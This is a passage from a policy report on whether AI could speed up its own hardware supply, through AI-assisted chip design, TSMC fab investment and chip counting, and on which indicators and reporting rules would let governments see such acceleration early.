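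The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The San Diego group wants to know whether the method beats good alternatives on public designs. Google's best evidence is that its engineers keep choosing AlphaChip's layouts for real products, but those designs are secret, so outsiders can't run simulated annealing on the same blocks. The critics could be right about the method's general merit even if it works well at Google.

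The dispute makes only a modest difference to the feedback loop. Shortening a chip's wires by 6 per cent does not make the chip 6 per cent faster, and if AlphaChip takes two months off a 36-month process, the next chip arrives only about 6 per cent sooner.

### Three results from AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in May 2025, can work on anything that a program can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A person supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes, and the evaluator tests them. The best correct versions go into a database, which the models draw on for their next proposals.

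Google used AlphaEvolve on a TPU circuit, on the code that trains Gemini and on the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Engineers had already heavily optimized the circuit, which does arithmetic. AlphaEvolve rewrote the circuit's Verilog code to remove redundant logic (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). After checking that the circuit still worked correctly, Google included the change in an upcoming TPU (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google gave no figure for the saving. It acknowledges in its technical paper on AlphaEvolve that ordinary design software, which processes the code at a later step, found the same improvement independently. The result was therefore a good demonstration but probably made no difference to the finished chip.

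The gains in software were larger and easier to measure. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication. This made one of Gemini's kernels (small programs that do heavy calculations on a chip) 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. If 23 per cent faster means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel takes about 19 per cent less time, so it must have accounted for a little over 5 per cent of training time. Google says AlphaEvolve also greatly reduces the engineering time that such work takes (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

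The third result was a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Google Cloud. That is like adding 7,000 machines for every million, without the wait to design or build them.

By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly. A daily.dev summary of a Google DeepMind post from that month reports that AlphaEvolve had optimized circuits for the next generation of TPUs. Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve* adds that one of its circuits was counterintuitive but efficient enough for Google to build into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find rules for managing fast-access memory, which had previously taken people months. These reports don't show how much AI improved the new TPU. To show that, Google would have to design the same chip with and without AlphaEvolve and publish both results.

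### Design agents, start-ups and OpenAI's chip

Most chip companies buy their design software from Cadence, Synopsys or Siemens. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that by September 2026 all three offered AI agents for chip design, largely built on NVIDIA's technology. The companies make different claims about how much their agents can do alone, but all the agents still depend on older tools. This is sensible, because an agent can propose a circuit and let established software check whether it works. It also means much of the schedule still depends on how fast those checks run.

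Synopsys's platform, Autopilot, has seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data. Synopsys is targeting the end of 2026 for general release (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). A chip design begun with Autopilot in January 2027 would reach data centres in January 2030 on a 36-month schedule, or in January 2029 if the agents cut design from 24 months to 12. Either way, the first measured results from these products are years away.

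Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to cut chip design from years to weeks. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it. NVIDIA's investment arm took part. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, notes that Ricursive had fewer than ten employees at the time, and that critics think AI can so far improve itself only in narrow tasks. The valuation reflects investors' hopes, which would form well before any chip existed.

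Faster design would also make it easier to match chips to AI models. A team starting a three-year project has to guess what kind of model people will want to run when it ends. A chip designed in three months could suit a model its designers already have. Lightspeed expects shorter projects to let companies develop models and chips together.

OpenAI has used its models to help design its own chip, which it is developing with the chip designer Broadcom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the company's podcast in October 2025 that the models had shortened the schedule and found large reductions in circuit area. He said human experts usually had the same ideas on their lists but would have needed perhaps another month to get to them. This is useful testimony about how AI helps, though OpenAI gave no measurements.

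### A better design or a better factory?

New chips usually do more computation per watt than older ones. Part of the gain comes from the design and part from the manufacturing process, which engineers name in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. AI that improves designs doesn't affect the manufacturing gain, so the cleanest way to measure its effect is to compare chips made on the same process.

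Google has such a pair from before it used AI in chip design. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi et al., 2021) gives the figures for TPU v2 and v3, both made at 16 nm, and for v4i, made at 7 nm. The table adds a recent NVIDIA pair, the H100 and B200, using NVIDIA's published specifications. The B200's manufacturing process is a refined version of the H100's. Performance is measured in peak trillions of operations per second in the same 16-bit number format, and power is the chip's rated maximum.

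| Older chip | Newer chip | Process | Performance per watt, old and new | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | TPU v3 | Same | 0.16 and 0.27 | 1.7 times |
| TPU v3 | TPU v4i | 16 nm to 7 nm | 0.27 and 0.79 | 2.9 times |
| NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA B200 | Nearly the same | 1.41 and 2.25 | 1.6 times |

TSMC advertised power savings of about 35 per cent for the step from 16 to 10 nm, and 40 per cent for the step from 10 to 7 nm. Together they would allow about 2.6 times as much computation per watt. The gain from TPU v3 to v4i was 2.9 times, which leaves a factor of only about 1.1 for better design. This estimate is rough, since v4i was built for running models and v3 for training them, but it shows how a large improvement between two generations can owe little to design.

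Engineers achieved the 1.7-fold gain from v2 to v3 without AI in about a year, mainly by doubling the number of matrix units and running the chip faster. A similar gain today would therefore not be evidence of a loop, even on an unchanged manufacturing process, though a tripling might be. The comparison is valid only if both figures use the same number format, because chipmakers often quote performance for shorter numbers, which need less work per operation.

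### Signs before the chip arrives

Five measurements could show that AI is speeding up chip design. In the table below, months are counted back from the first large batch of chips, on the 36-month schedule.

| Indicator | Who sees it first | Months before use |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers per design | The designer | Up to 36 |
| Time from specification to tape-out | The designer, then the foundry | 12 |
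| Number of tape-outs | The foundry | 12 |
| Performance per watt | The designer, by simulation before tape-out and by measurement on first silicon | More than 12 for the simulation, up to 6 for the measurement |
| Interval between generations | Customers and the public | About 0, unless the company announces its plans |

The number of engineers per design changes first. Sequoia Capital puts the cost of a 3 nm design at $600 million to $650 million, of which 50 to 70 per cent is labour. At an assumed $300,000 a year per engineer, that pays for roughly 1,000 to 1,500 engineer-years, or some 330 to 500 people for three years. If a company began assigning only 100 people to a design of similar difficulty, its design process would have changed. Outsiders would struggle to see this, because engineers move between projects and companies hire contractors. A firm might also keep all its staff and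 design five chips at once.

In that case the number of tape-outs would rise. A foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' designs) can count them without knowing the circuits. But a failed chip also leads to another tape-out, and in Siemens's 2024 survey only 14 per cent of projects had working chips on the first attempt. If AI made first attempts more reliable, it could reduce the number of tape-outs while speeding up design. The foundry should therefore count new designs and corrections separately.

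The time from specification to tape-out is the most direct measure, but it already ranges from 18 to 36 months in normal projects, so one 18-month project would prove nothing. Several 9-month projects at the leading edge would be hard to explain without automation. A foundry could estimate this time from the date it supplied the technical files designers need to lay out a chip for its process and the date it received the finished design. The estimate would exclude any work done before the foundry supplied the files.

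The interval between TPU generations is public but easy to misread. Google announced TPU v4 in May 2021, v5e in August 2023, Trillium in May 2024 and Ironwood in April 2025, with gaps of 27, 9 and 11 months. AlphaChip was doing more of the layout over this period, but demand for AI chips was also rising sharply, and Google had good reason to pay for more engineers and overlapping projects. A company that starts a three-year project every year will release a chip every year, whether or not it uses AI.

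### What foundries know and may report

Very few foundries can manufacture advanced AI chips, so a government could learn about most new designs by asking them. The United States has already built part of such a system, though its purpose is to prevent Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through intermediaries.

TSMC made chips for a Chinese company called Sophgo that turned out to be parts for Huawei's AI processors. It received the design, made the chips and shipped them without identifying the real customer. The link became public after the research firm TechInsights took apart a finished Huawei processor. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, put the number of these chips in the millions in an August 2026 letter.

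The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the country's export controls, then issued the rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau found that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that judging a chip's performance from the file is difficult anyway. So the rule relies on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are easier to check. It presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, which needs an export licence.

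A foundry can overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is approved or authorised. It can also do so by packaging the chip itself and confirming that it has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion, or by having one of 24 approved packaging companies confirm this.

The rule also requires foundries to report quarterly, but only on chips made for "authorised" designers, a provisional status for firms from Taiwan and certain other countries. Each report gives the designer, product names, model numbers if known, and quantities sold. It includes a customer questionnaire on matters such as whether the firm is genuine and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Foundries need not report on the 33 companies the rule approved from the start, which include Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The reports therefore leave out the companies most likely to run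 a chip design loop.

The quarterly reports also come too late to serve as an early warning. Each is due a month after its quarter ends, so the bureau learns of a sale one to four months afterwards. Samples sold six months after tape-out would be reported one to four months later still, and the first large batch only after delivery. If foundries reported each month's tape-outs within 30 days, the bureau would learn of a new design at least ten months before large numbers were in use. The report would need only the date, the process and whether the design was new, so the foundry would not have to open the design file. The rule already lets the bureau impose reporting requirements on approved designers that present concerns. But those concerns are about chips reaching the wrong buyer, so using the power to track the pace of design would probably require a new rule.

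Until recently it was unclear whether the government was enforcing the existing foundry rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a related set of worldwide chip controls, and Moolenaar complained in his letter that this had left the foundries' duties ambiguous. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, had treated the foundry rule as still in force and given designers until December 31, 2026, to apply for approved status. After that date, applicants can keep their authorized status for 180 days.

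The foundry rule became stricter on November 19, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and closed some of its loopholes. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean trade-press report, explains that a transistor count no longer suffices if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or if the designer itself is in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The change targets Chinese-backed shell companies that divide an AI chip into pieces, each below the transistor limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

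Design-software vendors could see signs even earlier than foundries, since customers use their tools throughout a project. A vendor knows how many licences it sells, and if its agents run on its own servers, it can also measure how much work they do. But customers guard unfinished designs closely, and many will insist on running the agents on their own machines. Industry-wide totals, such as the share of verification jobs that agents start, would reveal less about any one customer. Because there are only three large vendors, an independent body would have to combine the figures before publishing them.

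### Faster chips without a tape-out

Even a complete record of tape-outs would omit AlphaEvolve's two clearest successes, the faster kernel and the better scheduling. Both let existing machines do more work, and Google could deploy them without telling any supplier.

Writing kernels suits AI well because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. *CompoundingKernel* (November 2026), a paper on a system that improves its own kernel writing, cites many similar projects from the past two years. These include an NVIDIA experiment from February 2025, in which the DeepSeek-R1 model wrote kernels, and KernelFalcon, which the developers of the AI software library PyTorch described that November. Companies whose code is less optimised than Google's could gain well over 1 per cent. According to daily.dev's summary, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve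 to double the speed at which it trains one kind of model, which had the same effect on that job as buying twice as many chips.

Such gains can also distort estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a training run uses only a fraction of their peak speed. If better kernels raise this fraction from 40 to 50 per cent, the same chips do 25 per cent more useful computation in the same time. An outsider who estimates training computation from the number of chips and the length of the run, still assuming 40 per cent, will miss the extra computation and attribute the better model to a better algorithm.

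A laboratory can measure the fraction directly in every training run. If it also recorded how many of its kernels AI had written and how much faster each was than the one it replaced, it could estimate AI's contribution within days of a change. Foundries, design-software vendors and customs offices could not supply that estimate.

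## Fab investment: TSMC's Arizona plants

AI can rewrite software in days to make existing chips do more work, but a large increase in the number of chips eventually requires more factories, which take years to build. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is a good case for measuring how far in advance people can see a new fab coming, because the company and several levels of government have announced nearly every step.

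### From announcement to production

TSMC (2020) announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020. It planned to spend about $12 billion on the plant through 2029 and to start production in 2024, using a 5 nm process with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month (a wafer is a silicon disc on which a fab prints many chips at once). Construction began in April 2021. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) switched the plant to the newer N4 process, added a second fab to make 3 nm chips from 2026, and estimated that the two would cost about $40 billion.

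In July 2023, TSMC postponed the first plant's opening to 2025. Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage* quotes then-chairman Mark Liu, who blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. Liu considered flying in engineers from Taiwan, according to Gordon (2023). Fortune (2024) adds that workers struggled with safety and management problems, and that TSMC did not reach an agreement with the construction unions until late 2023.

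Regulation took time too. Liu's successor, C.C. Wei, complained that every step in Arizona required a permit and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, the South China Morning Post reported in January 2025. There were few rules for building chip plants, so TSMC spent $35 million drawing up 18,000 rules, according to TechSpot.

The plant entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement and three and a half after construction began. This was within the original target year, so the date given in 2020 proved more accurate than the 2023 correction.

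By contrast, the second fab's target for starting production slipped from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, then moved earlier. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that American customers pressed for an earlier start. In October 2026 TSMC settled on the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's investor call. The building was ready in 2025, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains that TSMC still has to install the equipment and get it to produce usable chips consistently, and customers have to qualify their designs on the new line.

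The table compares the Arizona fabs with three in Tainan, Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates for the second and third Arizona fabs. The dates for Fab 18, a 5 nm plant, are the ones TSMC (2018) gave at the plant's groundbreaking.

| Fab | Public by | Construction began | Equipment moves in | Volume production | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
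| Arizona, first | May 2020 | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 | 4.5 years |
| Arizona, second | December 2022 | By December 2022 | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (target) | 4.7 years |
| Arizona, third | April 2024 | April 2025 | September 2027 | By 2030 (target) | Up to 6 years |
| Tainan, Fab 18, first phase | January 2018 | January 2018 | Early 2019 | Early 2020 (plan) | 2 years |
| Tainan, 3 nm fab | April 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | First half of 2027 (target) | About 1 year |
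| Tainan, another 3 nm fab | October 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | First half of 2028 (target) | About 1.5 years |

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives similar figures from Exyte, which builds fabs. Exyte says building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and crews don't work around the clock.

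The last two rows matter most for governance. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said several times that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. He also announced the Tainan fab due in the first half of 2027, about a year after the call, so work on the building must have started well before investors learned what it was for.

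So construction time overstates how much notice the public gets. Suppose outsiders learn of a fab three months after TSMC settles its plans, and a government needs two years to design a measure and put it into effect. Those 27 months fit easily into the four and a half years available in Arizona, but they exceed the notice for either new Tainan fab. Taiwan's authorities, who handle the land, power and water, would have known sooner.

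### Money and robots

Revenue from AI already helps pay for fabs indirectly. Customers pay an AI company, which rents computing power from a cloud provider. The cloud provider buys chips from a designer such as NVIDIA, or designs its own, and whoever designed the chips pays TSMC to make them. TSMC spends part of that income on new fabs.

TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. In January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. It raised that range to $60 billion to $64 billion in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and promised another $100 billion for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. It left the 2026 range unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). For 2027, analysts expect about $75 billion on average,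 while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张.

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or roughly $22 billion. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by an average in the mid-to-high fifties per cent a year from 2024 to 2029, which would bring it to nine or ten times its 2024 level.

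Growth in spending overstates growth in chip output, though. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the October call. Each new process also needs more expensive equipment, so a dollar buys less wafer capacity at 2 nm than at 3 nm.

The physical half of the fab investment loop, in which AI and robots build and run the factories, has barely begun. Wei told investors in January that AI had raised productivity in TSMC's own fabs by 1 or 2 per cent. That is perhaps a quarter of a normal year's growth in capacity, and it needs no new building. AI also helps before production starts. In 2024 NVIDIA announced that TSMC was adopting its software for calculating the patterns on masks, the stencils that a lithography machine projects onto a wafer. NVIDIA said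 generative AI had doubled the software's speed.

Fabs are already highly automated, with overhead vehicles carrying wafers between machines. Most of the human work is building the plant, installing the equipment and keeping it running. More than 10,000 construction workers helped build the Arizona site. The 2023 delay came from a shortage of the skilled manual labor that robots would have to replace, and TSMC has reported no comparable use of AI there. *Design Architect* (2026), an August job notice from TSMC's new-fab design department in Phoenix, shows that the company was still seeking a person for design work.

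Labour figures would be a good way to detect whether machines are taking over more of the work. In 2020 TSMC planned to employ 1,600 people to process 20,000 wafers a month, or 80 people per thousand wafers. If a new plant of similar complexity opened with 20 people per thousand, or a crew a quarter of the usual size installed its equipment, machines would be doing much more of the work. A shorter schedule alone would be weaker evidence, since customer demand can also shorten schedules, as it did when TSMC brought forward its second Arizona fab.

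If robots do become good at this work, they will also shorten the advance warning from fab construction. For a fab that takes three years to build and two to ramp up, halving the construction time would cut the total from five years to three and a half.

### Telling a loop from a boom

Investment booms can happen without feedback from technology. TSMC had one during the pandemic, when chips were scarce and the company announced plans to spend $100 billion over three years. Its spending averaged about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then fell to about $30 billion in each of the next two years. Demand for electronics had risen and customers had stocked up on chips, then stopped adding to their stocks.

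The money would sustain itself if the chips earned enough to pay for a larger set of chips:

gain = (AI revenue earned per dollar of chips) × (share of that revenue spent on new chips)

Suppose $100 billion of chips earns $180 billion over its working life, and AI and cloud companies spend half of that on new chips. The gain is 0.9, so the earnings from each generation of chips fund a slightly smaller one, and growth depends on investors or on profits from other businesses. If better models raise the earnings to $240 billion, the gain is 1.2 and the number of chips can grow from chip earnings alone.

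A gain above 1 doesn't by itself prove the kind of feedback loop that matters here, because a company can reinvest its earnings in expansion without improving its product. In AI, the extra chips would have to produce better models, and those models would have to earn more per chip. Estimates from 80,000 Hours suggest this may be happening, since they show frontier companies' revenue growing faster than their computing power. But some of that revenue could come from first-time customers who would have tried AI even if the models had stopped improving.

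Asked in January about a possible AI bubble, Wei said he was "very nervous", because careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning the cloud providers, who showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and found that they were "very rich". This reassured him that they could pay for the chips, but a company can buy chips with advertising profits even if AI doesn't earn back the cost.

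By October, investors were worried about interest rates, financing and calls to slow AI development, and Asian chip stocks fell sharply. TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand, even after allowing for limits on power and on customers' finances. It had sent teams to the United States to inspect power supplies and data centre construction. But customers often order more than they need when supply is tight. The clearest test would be how far orders fell when outside money became scarce, since they would fall much more steeply in a boom than in a self-funding loop. A less painful test is to ask AI companies how much of their spending on computing comes from AI customers' payments. Reporting this would take one extra line in their accounts.

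### Indicators, in order of lead time

Building a fab leaves evidence at each stage. The list below runs from the earliest sign to the latest. The lead times are estimates for a new plant in the United States, based mainly on the Arizona dates.

| Indicator | Who sees it first | Time before volume production | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchases and announced plans | The company, then the public | 4 to 6 years | Plans change with the market |
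| Permits | Local government | 3 to 5 years | Permits seldom specify the product |
| Power and water connections | Utilities | 2 to 4 years | One connection can serve several fabs |
| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | 2 to 4 years | The roof hides the equipment |
| Investment guidance | Shareholders | 1 to 4 years | One total covers many sites |
| Orders for lithography machines | ASML | About 2 years | Buyers can redirect machines |
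| Hiring | The company, then job boards | 1 to 3 years | Some hires replace people who leave |
| Equipment shipments in customs data | Customs offices | 1 to 2 years | Records rarely identify the fab |

Land is the earliest sign because a company has to secure it before it knows exactly what to build. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported in January that TSMC had bought a second Phoenix site for $197 million, with room for at least five more fabs. TSMC announced the extra $100 billion six months later. When it broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, it still had not announced a production date.

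Permits are useful mainly at the application stage. Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* reports that construction of the third fab began almost as soon as officials approved it. TSMC was applying for permits for the fourth fab in January 2026, and Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that early construction was under way by April.

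Satellite images would have shown the second Arizona fab's finished shell in 2025, two years before its production date, but not that the shell was empty. Customs data show whether equipment has arrived, because advanced lithography machines cost more than $200 million each and a few noticeably change a month's trade figures. A government would get most of the value of the listed indicators by combining permit applications, which come early, with customs records, which are hard to dismiss.

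### From lithography machines to AI chips

Lithography machines also allow an estimate of how many chips a new fab could make. Printing advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. It sold 48 in 2025. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical year in which it sells 60. All the inputs are rough assumptions, though the printing speed is close to ASML's specification for a recent model.

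| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for AI chips | One-third of 60, with the rest going to memory and other chips | 20 machines |
| Exposures per machine | 200 wafers an hour, working 65 per cent of the time | 1.14 million a year |
| Finished wafers per machine | 20 EUV exposures for each 3 nm wafer | 57,000 a year |
| Usable pieces of silicon per wafer | 60 large pieces, of which 42 work well enough to sell | 2.4 million per machine |
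| AI chips per machine | Two pieces in each chip, as in NVIDIA's B200 | 1.2 million a year |
| AI chips from all 20 machines | | 24 million a year |

One year's machines could therefore add at most about 24 million AI chips to yearly output. This estimate falls to about 14 million with 25 exposures per wafer and 30 usable pieces, and rises to 36 million if half the machines go to AI chips instead of a third. TSMC's plan to adopt ASML's next generation of EUV machines in 2030 would also change the number of exposures.

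The estimate is useful because it is early. A buyer typically waits a year or more for a machine, then has to install it and bring the production line to full output. Someone who saw ASML's order book in December 2026 could calculate a ceiling on the growth in chip output through most of 2028. However, ASML decided to stop publishing quarterly order figures from 2026, so the public can see less of the order book than before.

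Equipment supply may become a limit on TSMC's expansion. In July the company foresaw no bottlenecks, but by October it said equipment was tight and expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026.

### Existing fabs can switch within months

None of the indicators above would detect an existing fab switching customers. A line that makes 3 nm phone processors can make 3 nm AI chips if a finished design is available, and the first packaged chips would come out five or six months after the switch. Under the assumptions in the lithography table, a fab processing 20,000 wafers a month, the size originally planned for Arizona, could make about 5 million AI chips a year if it made nothing else.

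The mix of chips TSMC sells can change substantially within two quarters. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 55 per cent of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 66 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32 to 22 per cent. Computing revenue grew by about $8 billion, and smartphone revenue fell by almost $2 billion. AI did not cause all of this, because phone chips usually sell less well after the holidays and the computing category includes ordinary processors. The new 2 nm process supplied only 3 per cent of wafer revenue, so most of the change happened on processes TSMC was already running.

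The company is also converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and shifting work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. S&P Global (2026) put the use of TSMC's fabs at 96.6 per cent in the second quarter, so additional AI chips mostly have to displace other production.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging also limit how far this can go. A modern AI chip combines large pieces of silicon with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and joining them requires advanced packaging. Packaging grew from about 8 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 to slightly over 10 per cent in 2025. Packaging used to get less than 10 per cent of the company's capital spending, but TSMC now sets aside 10 to 20 per cent for packaging, testing and mask making together. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the expansion is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county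 into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Arizona's first advanced packaging plant may open by 2028. A sudden rise in packaging orders would therefore be one of the best warnings that production lines for phone chips were about to switch to AI chips.

Memory would limit AI chip production long before ASML's machines did. Memory makers have estimated that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as an ordinary gigabyte. If each of the 24 million chips in the lithography example carried 192 gigabytes, as the B200 does, they would need 4.6 billion gigabytes. Making that would use the capacity for nearly 14 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 1.7 billion phones with 8 gigabytes each, which is more phones than people buy in a year.

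The 2026 memory shortage is a smaller example of this. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, by the market researcher IDC's estimate, supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects phone prices to rise by about 29 per cent this year and shipments to fall by about 14 per cent. It forecasts sales of about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

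Wei's remarks to investors changed in the same way. In January he expected higher memory prices to have no impact on TSMC. In April he saw a slightly softer market for phones and PCs, and by July he described price-sensitive products as "being challenged". In those six months, builders might have finished a fab's foundations. When phone makers cut their orders because memory is too expensive, they free up logic lines that can make AI chips, so a memory shortage can speed up the conversion of logic factories to AI production.

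Memory prices are public and change daily, which makes them the fastest indicator of this shift. But they also rise when memory makers have invested too little. Monthly figures on how many wafers memory makers allocate to high-bandwidth memory would separate the two causes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory.

### What states can run

Governments already control the export of chipmaking equipment. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld permission. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan tightened their rules on other advanced equipment after talks with the United States. Exporters must name the buyer, the destination and the machine when they apply for a licence, so the government has this information before anything ships, without inspecting a fab.

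The current controls target China, so they don't create a worldwide register of equipment. Building one would be fairly easy. A country could require notice of every shipment of EUV lithography machines, including those to allies, without refusing any. Since 60 machines ship a year, an official could keep the list in a spreadsheet. Deposition and etching machines, which add and remove layers of material, are more numerous and come from more companies, so it would make sense to begin with lithography.

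Restricting new machines would work slowly, because machines already in fabs would keep running and existing plants could still switch to AI chips. In the lithography example, cancelling 20 deliveries would prevent the extra 24 million chips a year but would not reduce current output. ASML's engineers also service the machines and supply spare parts, so withholding maintenance would reduce output sooner. It would also stop production of phones, cars and medical equipment, which makes it a poor tool for modest adjustments.

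Subsidies give a government another way to collect information. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants. The money is paid as the company reaches construction and production milestones, so officials have to know when it reaches them. A future award could also require the company to report its installed equipment, wafer capacity and share of output going to AI chips each quarter.

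But the $6.6 billion subsidy is only 2.5 per cent of the $265 billion now planned, so TSMC could probably afford to turn it down if the conditions were burdensome. Reports from Arizona would also leave out most of the company's production, which an American subsidy contract could not cover. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says that about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are finished.

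An agreement among supplier countries would cover more. The Netherlands has ASML, Japan has Tokyo Electron, and the United States has Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors, and South Korea has two of the three big memory makers. These five governments could each collect shipment and capacity figures from their own companies and exchange quarterly totals. That would be much easier to negotiate than a limit on production, since nobody would have to give up a factory. The agreement would not cover China's efforts to make its own equipment.

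But every one of these governments wants more fabs. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the July expansion as a result of a trade deal with Taiwan. Arizona's governor and Phoenix's mayor welcomed the expansion, citing jobs and economic strength. President Trump said at the December groundbreaking that the investment was $365 billion, but TSMC clarified that it was still $265 billion.

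This enthusiasm makes fabs easier to observe, because politicians announce them early and often, though their figures need checking against permits and equipment deliveries. It also further slows a government response that is already slow. An official who proposed delaying a fab would be asking colleagues to give up jobs they had already promised and risk losing the plant to another country. Permits and labour disputes have probably delayed advanced fabs in Arizona more than any AI policy has, and federal and Arizona officials have been trying to remove those obstacles.

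## Counting chips and data centres

Most AI chips end up in buildings large enough to see from space, so a state can estimate how many chips a laboratory could be using even if it knows nothing about the laboratory's research. This estimate puts an upper limit on the laboratory's computation, but not on what it achieves with that computation. If researchers halve the computation that a model needs, satellite images won't show the change.

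### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Its analysts learn of most sites from news and documents, but find some by accident. For example, they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park. They tell data centres from warehouses by looking for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

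The cooling units reveal the most, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Analysts estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and size of its fans. Then

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the maximum power that the computers and their network equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, had seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implies 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW.

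Few estimates are that close. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site estimated at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for one building.

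Estimating a site's computation from its power also requires knowing the type of chip. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 100 MW can run about 69,000 of NVIDIA's H100s or about 48,000 of the newer GB200s. Each GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the GB200s provide about 121,000 "H100-equivalents", the unit analysts use to compare chips. Analysts usually infer the type of chip from who owns the site and what that company was buying at the time.

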